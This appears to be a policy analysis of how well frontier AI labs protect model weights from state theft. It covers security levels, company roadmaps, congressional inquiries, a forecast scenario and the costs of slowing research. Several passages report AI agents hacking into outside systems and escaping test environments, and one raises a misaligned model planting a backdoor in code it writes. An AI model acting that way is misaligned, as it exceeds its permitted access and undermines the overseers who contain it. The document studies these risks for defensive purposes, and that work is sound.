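| Automate or dramatically accelerate research | Experimental security projects and close monitoring of its own AI development (no attacker named) | Security roughly in line with SL4 (OC4) |

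The threshold for automated research closely resembles a capability surge. A lab crosses it if its AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. It also crosses it if the pace of progress doubles, AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which puts the company near the second condition, although whether the trend seems likely to accelerate further is largely a matter of judgment.

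At that stage, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to show that the possibility of stealing weights hasn't made anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects SL4 to be roughly enough for this, so a lab with surging capabilities that followed the recommendation would still be one level below the security needed to stop a top-priority operation.

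Anthropic's reason for not acting alone is also weakest during a surge. If several labs have similar models, a state can steal from the least secure one, so better protection at Anthropic may achieve little. But if Anthropic is far ahead, only its weights are worth an OC5 operation, and whether the state gets them depends on Anthropic's security.

Anthropic's policy partly allows for this. If the company has a model that crosses the research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That case would broadly follow the industry recommendations, so it would presumably include SL4. But the promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Clear evidence about competitors would also be hard to get, because they keep their best models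 internal too.

### Anthropic's own view of its security

On 19 October 2026 Anthropic updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. The company hopes to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". But it says it cannot promise any specific level of protection against future attackers, because their methods keep changing.

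The largest security goal in Anthropic's roadmap is to complete a strong majority of an internal list of improvements by 1 July 2027. The company thinks its AI could plausibly fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the surge could begin several months before Anthropic met that goal.

Anthropic appears to regard the strongest attackers as a problem for later. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of older roadmap entries, explains the company's most ambitious security projects by saying that it may "at some point in the future" become a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. Yet Arnold and Amodei himself thought in 2025 that spies were already targeting the labs. The two positions are compatible if those spies were running operations at OC4 or below, but a lab would have trouble telling from the inside which level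 it was facing.

The projects show how far Anthropic still is from SL5. By the end of September, it had built prototypes of isolated working environments, mainly to measure how much they would slow its researchers down, and had put little effort into the physical security that should go with them. In October it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", so its ordinary systems presumably still have outside connections. It had also started digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which helps to detect whether a model's outputs have been altered in transit but would not stop a thief from copying the weights.

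Catching an insider depends on good records, and Anthropic's are still incomplete. It aims to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by employees and by other AI systems. Until it has them, an insider would have a better chance of going unnoticed.

### The other labs' promises

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published safety policies. Stelling and colleagues assessed AI companies' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found the policies weak overall. Anthropic scored 34 per cent, the median company 18 per cent and Cohere, a Canadian developer, 8 per cent. A company that copied the best practice from every competitor would have scored 54 per cent.

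These scores cover every part of risk management, so they are not security ratings. Protection against theft is one part of the risk treatment category, where the median score was 21 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether a company's policy contained a promise, not how good the promise was or whether the company kept it, so a lab with excellent security and a short policy would score badly.

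The wording of the companies' promises is more informative than their scores. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and tended to promise future protections without specifying them. Nobody can place a promise of "appropriate" security on RAND's scale, because the companies don't say which attackers it should stop.

The labs' policies also often leave unclear who would be responsible for keeping the promises. Among the policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025, only Anthropic's described a senior officer in charge of risk in any detail. Those of Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 mentioned a similar role, while those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not.

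The law may encourage this vagueness. California requires large developers to publish their policies and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. A company that promises to resist a foreign state risks a fine if it fails, while one that promises only reasonable care runs little risk. A lab's lawyers would therefore have a reason to make its published promises weaker than its actual security.

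A company that publishes changes to its commitments can also look worse than its competitors. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. Outsiders know that Anthropic narrowed its promise on insiders because Anthropic listed the change and gave its reasons, whereas a company that had never mentioned insiders would have had no such change to report.

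### Estimates from people close to the labs

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, has given the clearest public estimate of the labs' security levels. In a talk on 30 May 2025, she guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3 (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*). She thought the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work, and that some others were still much lower.

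She stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. It deserves some weight because her group had about 40 members from across the industry and she dealt with the companies directly. But she was also trying to persuade her audience that SL5 was urgent, and she did not name the labs or describe a test that others could repeat.

She said in her talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected labs to phase this out. An attacker could then get the weights by stealing or hacking a single computer. RAND's standard for SL2 and above includes keeping weights off laptops, so a lab that still allowed this would not have reached SL2, which makes the low end of the range easier to believe.

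Harris and Harris's report for Gladstone AI, published the month before, was harsher about the labs. It can't confirm her estimate, though, because it relied heavily on unnamed insiders and concentrated on weaknesses. Some of those weaknesses also have little to do with weights. Researchers' loose talk threatens algorithmic secrets more than weights, and cheap attacks on data centres are more a risk of sabotage than of theft. A lab could have both problems and still protect its weights at SL3.

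In April 2026, two Republican senators cited the report's claims about Chinese pressure on researchers when they wrote to nine AI companies. At a congressional hearing that month, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, said the United States could not protect its model weights if the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) decided to steal them, according to the Democrats on the Select Committee on the CCP. His claim is consistent with RAND's view that no lab could reach SL5, but he offered no evidence about any particular lab.

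Thiergart's estimate is well over a year old, and the labs have since tightened their security. The most advanced labs may now have a fairly solid SL3 with some parts of SL4. Anthropic's published plans are consistent with this, since ASL-3 resembles SL3 and the company has only begun to add stronger controls. It is unlikely that any lab has reached a complete SL4, which requires specialised hardware and strict software rules. This assessment is inferred from public documents and is better supported for Anthropic than for the other labs.

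### Confirmed failures

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published some of the internal source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. According to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026), the company blamed human error in packaging the software and said the release was "not a security breach". A spokesperson told Axios that it had not exposed sensitive customer data or credentials.

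The company's description is fair because nobody had to break in, but a foreign competitor could read the code as easily as if it had stolen it. On RAND's scales, the mistake is relevant to the lowest insight security levels, because even an amateur could have downloaded the code. The mistake did not expose the weights, and the code of a product that customers run is probably much less valuable than a secret training method. However, a company that spends heavily on protection against spies can still disclose a secret by accident.

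A longer failure involved contractors whom Anthropic pays to talk to its models and judge their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of these conversations. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable would-be weapon-makers it worries about.

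The failure is relevant to how well Anthropic checks people vetted by another firm, which matters from SL3 upwards. It does not show that Anthropic fell short of SL3, because these contractors could use the models but could not copy the weights. The gap lasted about 11 months at a company that had just introduced its strictest protections.

The most worrying incidents of 2026 involved the labs' own models. OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into secure systems belonging to others, and Meta and Google said they had seen similar behaviour. These were not cases of foreign espionage, and the companies have not reported that any agent took model weights. But Thiergart had argued a year earlier that labs should treat their AI systems as a new type of insider threat. If an agent finds an unexpected way out of a test environment, data might leave by the same route, and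 a foreign intelligence service that could secretly give an agent instructions might use it. Controls on this risk, like those on other insider threats, are part of SL3 and above.

These cases are an incomplete record and weak evidence of which lab is safest. Anthropic appears in all of them partly because it disclosed more. OpenAI kept quiet about the 2023 theft from its employee forum for more than a year, and companies can't disclose intrusions they never detect.

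### Congress asks for answers

Members of Congress spent much of 2026 trying to get better information. On 29 April, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and four other companies. Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) reproduces their nine questions. In the bluntest, they asked whether the company currently believed it could robustly secure its weights and other sensitive knowledge from Chinese attackers. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) notes that the senators paid particular attention to insiders, not just hackers.

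The senators asked how many people had direct or indirect privileged access to the weights, and how that number had changed. The answers would have been easy to compare with RAND's SL3, which would let no more than 20 people copy the weights. A company that counted several hundred people with privileged access would have to explain what stopped each of them from taking a copy. The senators also asked whether companies would tell the government if they suspected a foreign actor had copied a model. None of the nine companies appears to have published its answers.

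Senator Jim Banks (2026) returned to the subject on 6 August, after the first reports of agents breaking into outside systems, and asked how difficult it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful undisclosed models. A surge would make these models the most valuable, but Anthropic does not promise them stronger security than its released models in either its roadmap or its main policy.

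Four days later, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent security failures. Both companies replied. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Casar acknowledged that they had provided some information but complained that neither had been as open as the members had asked.

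On 30 September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), the developer of Grok. According to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain unlawful access to the companies' model weights, and asked what defences they had against such theft.

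Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley, argued that a country's security and economic prospects had never depended so much on the cybersecurity of a few companies. He thought China could eliminate the American lead in AI by stealing an advanced model. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and any answers they have since given Khanna do not seem to be public.

A list of known attempts would be useful but easy to misread. A lab that reported 200 attempts might be under heavier attack than one that reported five, or it might be better at detecting them. The strongest attackers would probably not appear on either list. Answers to Khanna's second request could reveal more, particularly if a company said which attackers its defences were meant to stop and who had tested them.

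### Secrecy as a defence

The labs have a good reason to say little about their security. Anthropic redacts the public version of its roadmap partly to avoid giving attackers too much information about its current protections. A foreign service that had a list of missing controls and the dates they were due would know where to attack and how long it had.

But Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all its full-time employees. A foreign service with one recruit among them could read it, so the redactions mainly keep it from the public and weaker attackers. Anthropic has restricted its complete risk reports more tightly. Since July it has had to share them with at least 200 employees, rather than everyone with regular clearance. That is an improvement, but it still leaves a foreign service plenty of people to approach.

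A lab can publish how well its defences do in tests without revealing how they work. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around its filters against biological weapons, and compared it with outside experts competing for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and Anthropic published that result without explaining how to get past the filters. It could similarly reveal how many professional teams it has hired to try to steal its weights, what access they started with and how far they got.

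A lab could also let an independent expert see the details in confidence, as Anthropic let METR do with its evidence on the pace of research. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviews of its risk reports in some circumstances. It requires the reviewers to have experience in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, but not in breaking into networks. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether they work. Congress would not necessarily learn from either review which of RAND's categories of attacker the company can stop.

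### The distance to SL5

If the best labs are now at about SL3, they are two levels below the SL5 needed against a top-priority operation, and a lab still at SL2 is three levels below. The levels are not evenly spaced, so comparing the attackers gives a better sense of the gap. An OC5 operation can have a hundred times as many people and a thousand times as much money as the largest operation that SL3 is meant to stop, and up to 100,000 times as much money as the lone professional hacker whom SL2 is meant to stop.

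The difference in the chance of theft may be much smaller than this, depending on how the defences fail. In the earlier example of independent layers that each fail half the time, an attempt is 64 times as likely to succeed against SL3's two layers as against SL5's eight. If one attempt in 20 also finds a weakness that opens every layer, an attempt is only about five times as likely to succeed against SL3 as against SL5.

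A capability surge could also begin before labs reach SL5. In May 2025, Thiergart's group hoped to make SL5 possible within three years, or by about mid-2028. Its 2026 standard aims for 2028 or 2029, so the target is no earlier after more than a year of work. If AI began to accelerate research dramatically in early 2027, as Anthropic thinks plausible, even a lab that met the target would spend the first one to nearly three years of the surge without SL5.

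## Could a lab raise its security after a surge had begun?

A lab that noticed its own surge might want to go from about SL3 to SL5 at once. RAND expects the hardest protections to take years, but the surge in the earlier example lasts six months, during which the lab makes 30 months' worth of ordinary progress. The lab would therefore have to rely on measures it could take quickly and on those it had started before the surge.

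A foreign intelligence service has much the same problem, since an OC5 operation also takes years. The outcome depends heavily on what each side prepared before the surge. A service that already has a recruit in the lab or a hidden foothold in its network has a large advantage, because new barriers to entry don't remove access it already has.

### Measures that take days, months and years

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, most organisations with sensitive AI techniques could introduce the ISL1 and ISL2 measures quickly, and frontier developers could probably begin on ISL3 today. Several ISL4 measures need significant lead time. ISL5 takes longest because it requires specialised buildings, official accreditation and perhaps coordination with the government, which can take years. The study doesn't give a schedule for each measure, so the split between days and months in this table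 is an estimate.

| Time needed | What a lab could do | What would remain exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Cut the list of people who can reach the newest weights; pause work on the model; stop outside use; close fast connections out of the data centres | Anything an intruder can already reach, and everything staff remember |
| Months | Replace direct access to the weights with controlled programs; divide the network; monitor staff accounts; improve screening | Flaws known only to states, tampered hardware, well-trained spies |
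| Years | Build isolated and shielded sites; get staff cleared; set up separate suppliers; verify hardware | Some top-priority operations |

Limiting access to fewer people is probably the best quick measure, because it reduces the number of possible insiders without stopping research. But people who lose access still know the current methods, so the measure protects future discoveries better than existing ones. Stopping outside use of the model ends distillation and removes one route for hidden data, but the lab loses its income from that model.

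Hiring can also help within months. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes labs recruiting from intelligence agencies, reportedly including the CIA in OpenAI's case. A former intelligence officer can recognise an approach by a foreign service, but no longer has the agency's legal powers or access to its secret files.

The slowest measures also change how the research is organised. At ISL5, nobody is allowed to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and each compartment may need its own suppliers so that one compromised supplier can't expose them all. A lab would have to reorganise its teams to follow these rules while its research was moving faster than ever.

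Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any lab that may need ISL3 or higher within several years to start on buildings, staff screening and supplier checks. Starting early doesn't oblige the lab to use them. A lab with an isolated building ready could move a model into it during a surge, but a lab with only a plan would still have to find a site.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, follows a fictional leading American lab, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI takes over AI research. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) estimated how secure both labs would be, using more exact definitions of RAND's security levels. For model weights, a lab reaches a level only if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the attacker that level is defined against from stealing them within two months. For algorithmic secrets, it must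 keep that attacker from getting a tenth of the most important 10 kilobytes of the past month's information.

His figures for OpenBrain were:

| Date | Level for weights | Level for secrets | Pace of AI research | Staff with broad access to secrets | Of whom compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1.05 times | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 times | 1,500 | 10 |
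| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2 times | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 5 times | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 25 times | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 1,000 times | 100 | 0 |

Dean's text is a little less optimistic than his figures and puts level 5 for secrets in 2028.

In the scenario, China steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027. The American government finds out within a month and steps in to help. OpenBrain first closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres, so that a similar theft of its next model would take more than three months. This is a sensible quick measure, but the delay may be shorter than that. If a useful copy is only a tenth the size of the full file, as RAND advises labs to assume, a theft expected to take three months would take about nine days.

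In the forecast, a lab needs about 12 months to raise its security from level 3 to level 5, even if the government makes this a top priority. Research speeds up in that time from twice to 1,000 times the ordinary rate, so the lab gets the best protection only after most of the surge has happened.

Dean based his 12 months partly on polls at security workshops. In November 2024, 27 people answered a question about whether a government could bring a whole frontier project to SL5 in less than six months if it made AI security its first defence priority and had more than $100 billion to spend. Twenty-two per cent thought it could, and 56 per cent disagreed. Most also thought that no company would reach SL5 unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped. In a smaller poll two months later, participants gave a 42 per cent chance that a data centre on the scale of OpenAI's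 Stargate would meet SL5 before 2028. The percentages are rough because the groups were small and made up of people who had chosen to attend workshops on the subject.

Several of the forecast's assumptions have held up well. Dean expected AI to double the pace of research by December 2026, and METR put Anthropic at about twice its earlier pace in October, though the two define the pace differently. The labs' security around model weights also seems to be near his level 3. He expected the Chinese frontier to be about six months behind, and *After Mythos*, a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the gap at seven to eight months.

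His prediction about China's companies looks worse. He thought China would begin merging them into one national project around mid-2026, which would give the country a head start on security. In September, American agencies were still describing six separate companies copying overlapping skills from the same American models.

The theft is forecast for early 2027, so nobody can check that prediction yet. The rise from twice to 1,000 times the ordinary pace of research in a single year is by far the most speculative part of the forecast. If the pace grows more slowly, the lab will do much less research during 12 months of security work.

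### What the labs did in 2026

The summer of 2026 partly tested how fast labs can tighten security after an alarming incident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In August, Reuters reported, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra, a then-unreleased model, unless the work met new security requirements. OpenAI also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to a later Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

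The pause was a response to Astra's own hacking ability, and the changes that followed were also mainly meant to contain models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company cut its training clusters off from the internet, isolated models from the underlying computers and had teams of its strongest models try to get out. These barriers would also obstruct a thief trying to send weights out over the internet. They would do less against someone who logged in as an employee, because containing the models in a cluster doesn't necessarily restrict the staff who run it.

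Anthropic's move also covered reliability and privacy work, which mostly benefits customers, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 150 engineers are working against foreign spies. The full 150 is larger than the security team that RAND asks for at SL4, but that team also needs people with direct experience of state hackers. That experience takes years to acquire, though engineers from other projects can write code and fix systems right away.

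OpenAI restructured its research systems within about four months of the July incident. That is much faster than RAND's schedule for ISL5, probably because the company was changing networks and software and didn't have to put up new buildings or wait for clearances.

A case from the months after August also suggests that such changes can miss spying by employees. Prosecutors allege that in late September an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that searches found similar components and photographs of other parts of the office. According to a court filing, Alfozan had also used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. None of this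 establishes that a Saudi intelligence service directed him, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

Federal agents arrested him within weeks, so someone was watching. But better network security could not have kept a recorder out of a meeting room. ISL4 measures such as soundproof rooms and searches at the door are meant for this kind of threat.

In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic gave a narrower account, saying that the data included business contacts and basic user records. On either account, two months of extra work had not closed every route to Anthropic's internal systems. The 150 engineers may have been working on other defenses, since a lab in a hurry would reasonably secure the weights first.

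The 2026 responses show that a leading lab will stop valuable work for security. OpenAI later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and it admits its new requirements slow releases. But it acted after its own models had publicly attacked another company. A warning about spies would usually be secret and uncertain, and a surging lab would have more to lose by stopping.

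Former employees doubt that OpenAI would make the same choice about spies. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT, and that some came to think management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

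### Does AI help the thief or the lab?

AI has already made it easier to break into a lab. In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to get into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there into some of the company's internal systems. The Indian Express reports that these systems included the repository where OpenAI keeps much of its code. OpenAI says the repository does not contain its models' weights or critical details. But the attackers were a very small team on RAND's scale, with no state backing.

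AI also removes an accidental protection. The repository was so dense and complicated that its disorder may have put off some attackers, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

Britain's simulated attack on a company, which AI models could attempt very cheaply, supports the same conclusion. A simulation may not include an alert security team, so the result is better evidence of what an attempt costs than of its chance of success against a real lab. The low cost still matters because it lets a state try many more times.

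The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that attackers will tend to benefit first from a new tool because they can use it as soon as they have it. Defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval, coordinate with others and install it on systems that must not fail.

During a surge, the lab would have a large advantage over other defenders because it would have the newest model before anyone else. It could use the model to attack its own systems first and fix the weaknesses it finds. OpenAI announced a project of this kind on 2 November. Researchers from Cathedral, the firm that had just claimed to have hacked Anthropic, would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defences and test repairs.

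Dean tried to quantify this advantage, forecasting that by August 2027 the American lab's AI will be able to do as much hacking in a working day as a top team of 250 people, while the Chinese rival's AI will match a team of 60. The American figure falls between RAND's headcounts for OC4 and OC5 operations. He tentatively expected both sides to approach a point in 2028 where defence has the upper hand. The American lab's advantage would shrink, though, if the rival stole a recent model and used it to steal the next one.

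AI would help a lab most with software work, such as reviewing code, replacing fragile components and searching records for suspicious behaviour. It can't do construction work or supply the ten-year employment history that a candidate may lack. Having AI write most of the security code would also create a new risk, because, as Dean points out, a misaligned model could plant a back door for itself in code it was asked to write. After the incidents of July, a lab would want people to check that code, which would use up some of the time AI had saved.

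### What a government could add

IFP has proposed a national AI security sprint lasting two to three years. The White House would coordinate the work of the defence, commerce, energy and intelligence agencies in five areas:

- **Software.** The NSA would share its methods for auditing code, and the military research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs.
- **Hardware.** Agencies would release or license anti-tamper technology that the government has so far kept to itself, and map where AI chips and their components come from.
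- **Staff.** The government would develop screening for people with sensitive access, with exceptions to employment law where necessary. The nuclear industry already has a precedent.
- **Buildings.** The government would build pilot sites first and then full-scale SL5 data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.
- **Operations.** The NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every quarter, using secret software flaws, break-ins and deception, as a foreign state would.

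IFP argues that companies won't do this by themselves. A lab bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or corrupts its model, and a lab that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. IFP's plan would therefore give the country the option of SL5 without forcing any lab to adopt it immediately.

The sprint's timing matters more than its budget. If it began alongside a surge that kept running at five times the ordinary pace, the lab would make 10 to 15 years' worth of ordinary progress before the sprint ended. IFP says that if national security depended on protecting these systems tomorrow, the country would still be years from being able to do it.

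The pilot sites could help sooner. IFP wants them to run finished models but not train new ones, and to provide emergency protection for models whose importance becomes clear only after training. If a site already existed, a surging lab could move its best model there. The lab would still have to train the successor elsewhere, and in a surge the successor would soon be the more valuable target.

American agencies currently offer much less than this, at least in public. They arrested Alfozan and warned the labs about distillation. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked its AI strategy as "ad-hoc". IAPS wants the NSA's AI Security Center to extend its industry partnerships to frontier developers and their data centres, so that it can help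 detect threats. On 30 November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) was still urging Washington to stop treating lab security as a private business decision.

The labs would welcome some of this help. *Beyond corporate promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that AI companies have asked for easier cooperation with national security departments, which have intelligence about foreign hackers that no company can collect.

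Threats against the thief could take effect sooner than any new construction. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage above every other priority, including every technical measure. A president can threaten sanctions in a day, which raises R, the expected cost of exposure in the earlier formula. But a threat works only if the thief expects to be caught. Participants in one of Dean's polls gave the American government a 47 per cent chance of discovering a theft of weights within a month.

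Government help could also limit access to the model. Under IFP's plan, the state would own the full-scale data centres. As owner of the only secure site, it would have a strong say in who could use the model there, and foreign researchers might be shut out altogether. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a joint project between the United States, its allies and companies, partly because he thinks it would be more legitimate than a purely national one. He also expects such institutions to take years or even decades to build, so they would have to exist before the surge.

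Competition law may restrict cooperation between labs. The labs have asked Congress for legal protection to work together against theft and distillation. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests granting this protection only to labs that regularly release capable open-weight models. Such releases would make older models less worth stealing, but would not protect a model that a lab keeps internal.

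### The price of slowing down

The forum participant who wanted "state-proof" security argued that a lab needs SL5 protection for its weights by the time AI makes its research ten times faster. They added that the lab would soon afterwards need the same level of protection for its methods and against unauthorised use of the model inside the lab.

Unauthorised use is easy to overlook because it doesn't require stealing the weights. A foreign service with secret access could run the model on the lab's own chips and have it work on, say, weapons research. The answers would be small enough to pass almost any limit on outgoing data.

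"Ten times faster" could refer to the labour that AI adds or to overall progress. Anthropic's staff polls suggest that the company may already have passed that mark on labour, since employees put the multiplier on their own productivity at about 12, but METR's estimate for overall progress is only about two. The same participant accepted that full protection might matter less if AI added that much labour while other bottlenecks held progress back, but still wanted SL5. Overall progress is the better trigger, because it determines how large a lead a thief could wipe out.

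A lab can gather its model weights in one place, so it makes sense to protect them first when a security measure is expensive. It would be a mistake to delay cheap measures elsewhere until the weights are secure, because a lab can restrict who reads its research notes on the first day of a surge, long before its weights are safe from theft by a state.

The critic in that exchange objected that the necessary security would practically shut a lab down and give the lead to any developer that didn't adopt it. The critic preferred that labs prepare for the consequences of theft, but doubted that they would do even that, because they would first have to admit that their defences would probably fail.

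The strength of this objection depends on how much the added security slows the lab and how likely theft is without it. Suppose the lab that starts 4 months ahead runs at five times the ordinary pace for 6 months, and a theft at the end would wipe out its whole lead. Without the added security, the lead before any theft is 4 + (5 − 1) × 6 = 28 months, and the average lead is 28 × (1 − p) months, where p is the chance of theft. If the added security halves the pace and cuts the chance of theft to 5 per cent, the lead before any theft is 4 + (2.5 − 1) × 6 = 13 months, or about 12.4 months on average allowing for theft. The added security therefore gives the lab a larger average lead only if p is above 56 per cent.

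| Effect of security on the pace | Lead after 6 months, if nobody steals the model | Security pays if the chance of theft without it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth, to 4 times ordinary | 22 months | 25% |
| Halves, to 2.5 times ordinary | 13 months | 56% |
| Falls to the ordinary pace | 4 months | 86% |

The critic is therefore right to oppose security that nearly halts research, unless theft is almost certain. Measures that slow research by a fifth are much easier to justify. These thresholds are based only on the lab's lead. They would be lower for a lab or government that also feared what a thief might do with an unguarded model, and higher if a chip shortage kept the thief from fully catching up.

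A lab could also build up a lead first, then pause its research to raise its security. With a 28-month lead, it could pause for more than two years, about as long as IFP's sprint, before a rival working at the ordinary pace caught up. But it would have built that lead under its old security, and a single theft would erase it. At the pace METR measured, the lead after six months would be only 10 months, less than half the time needed for even the shortest version of the sprint.
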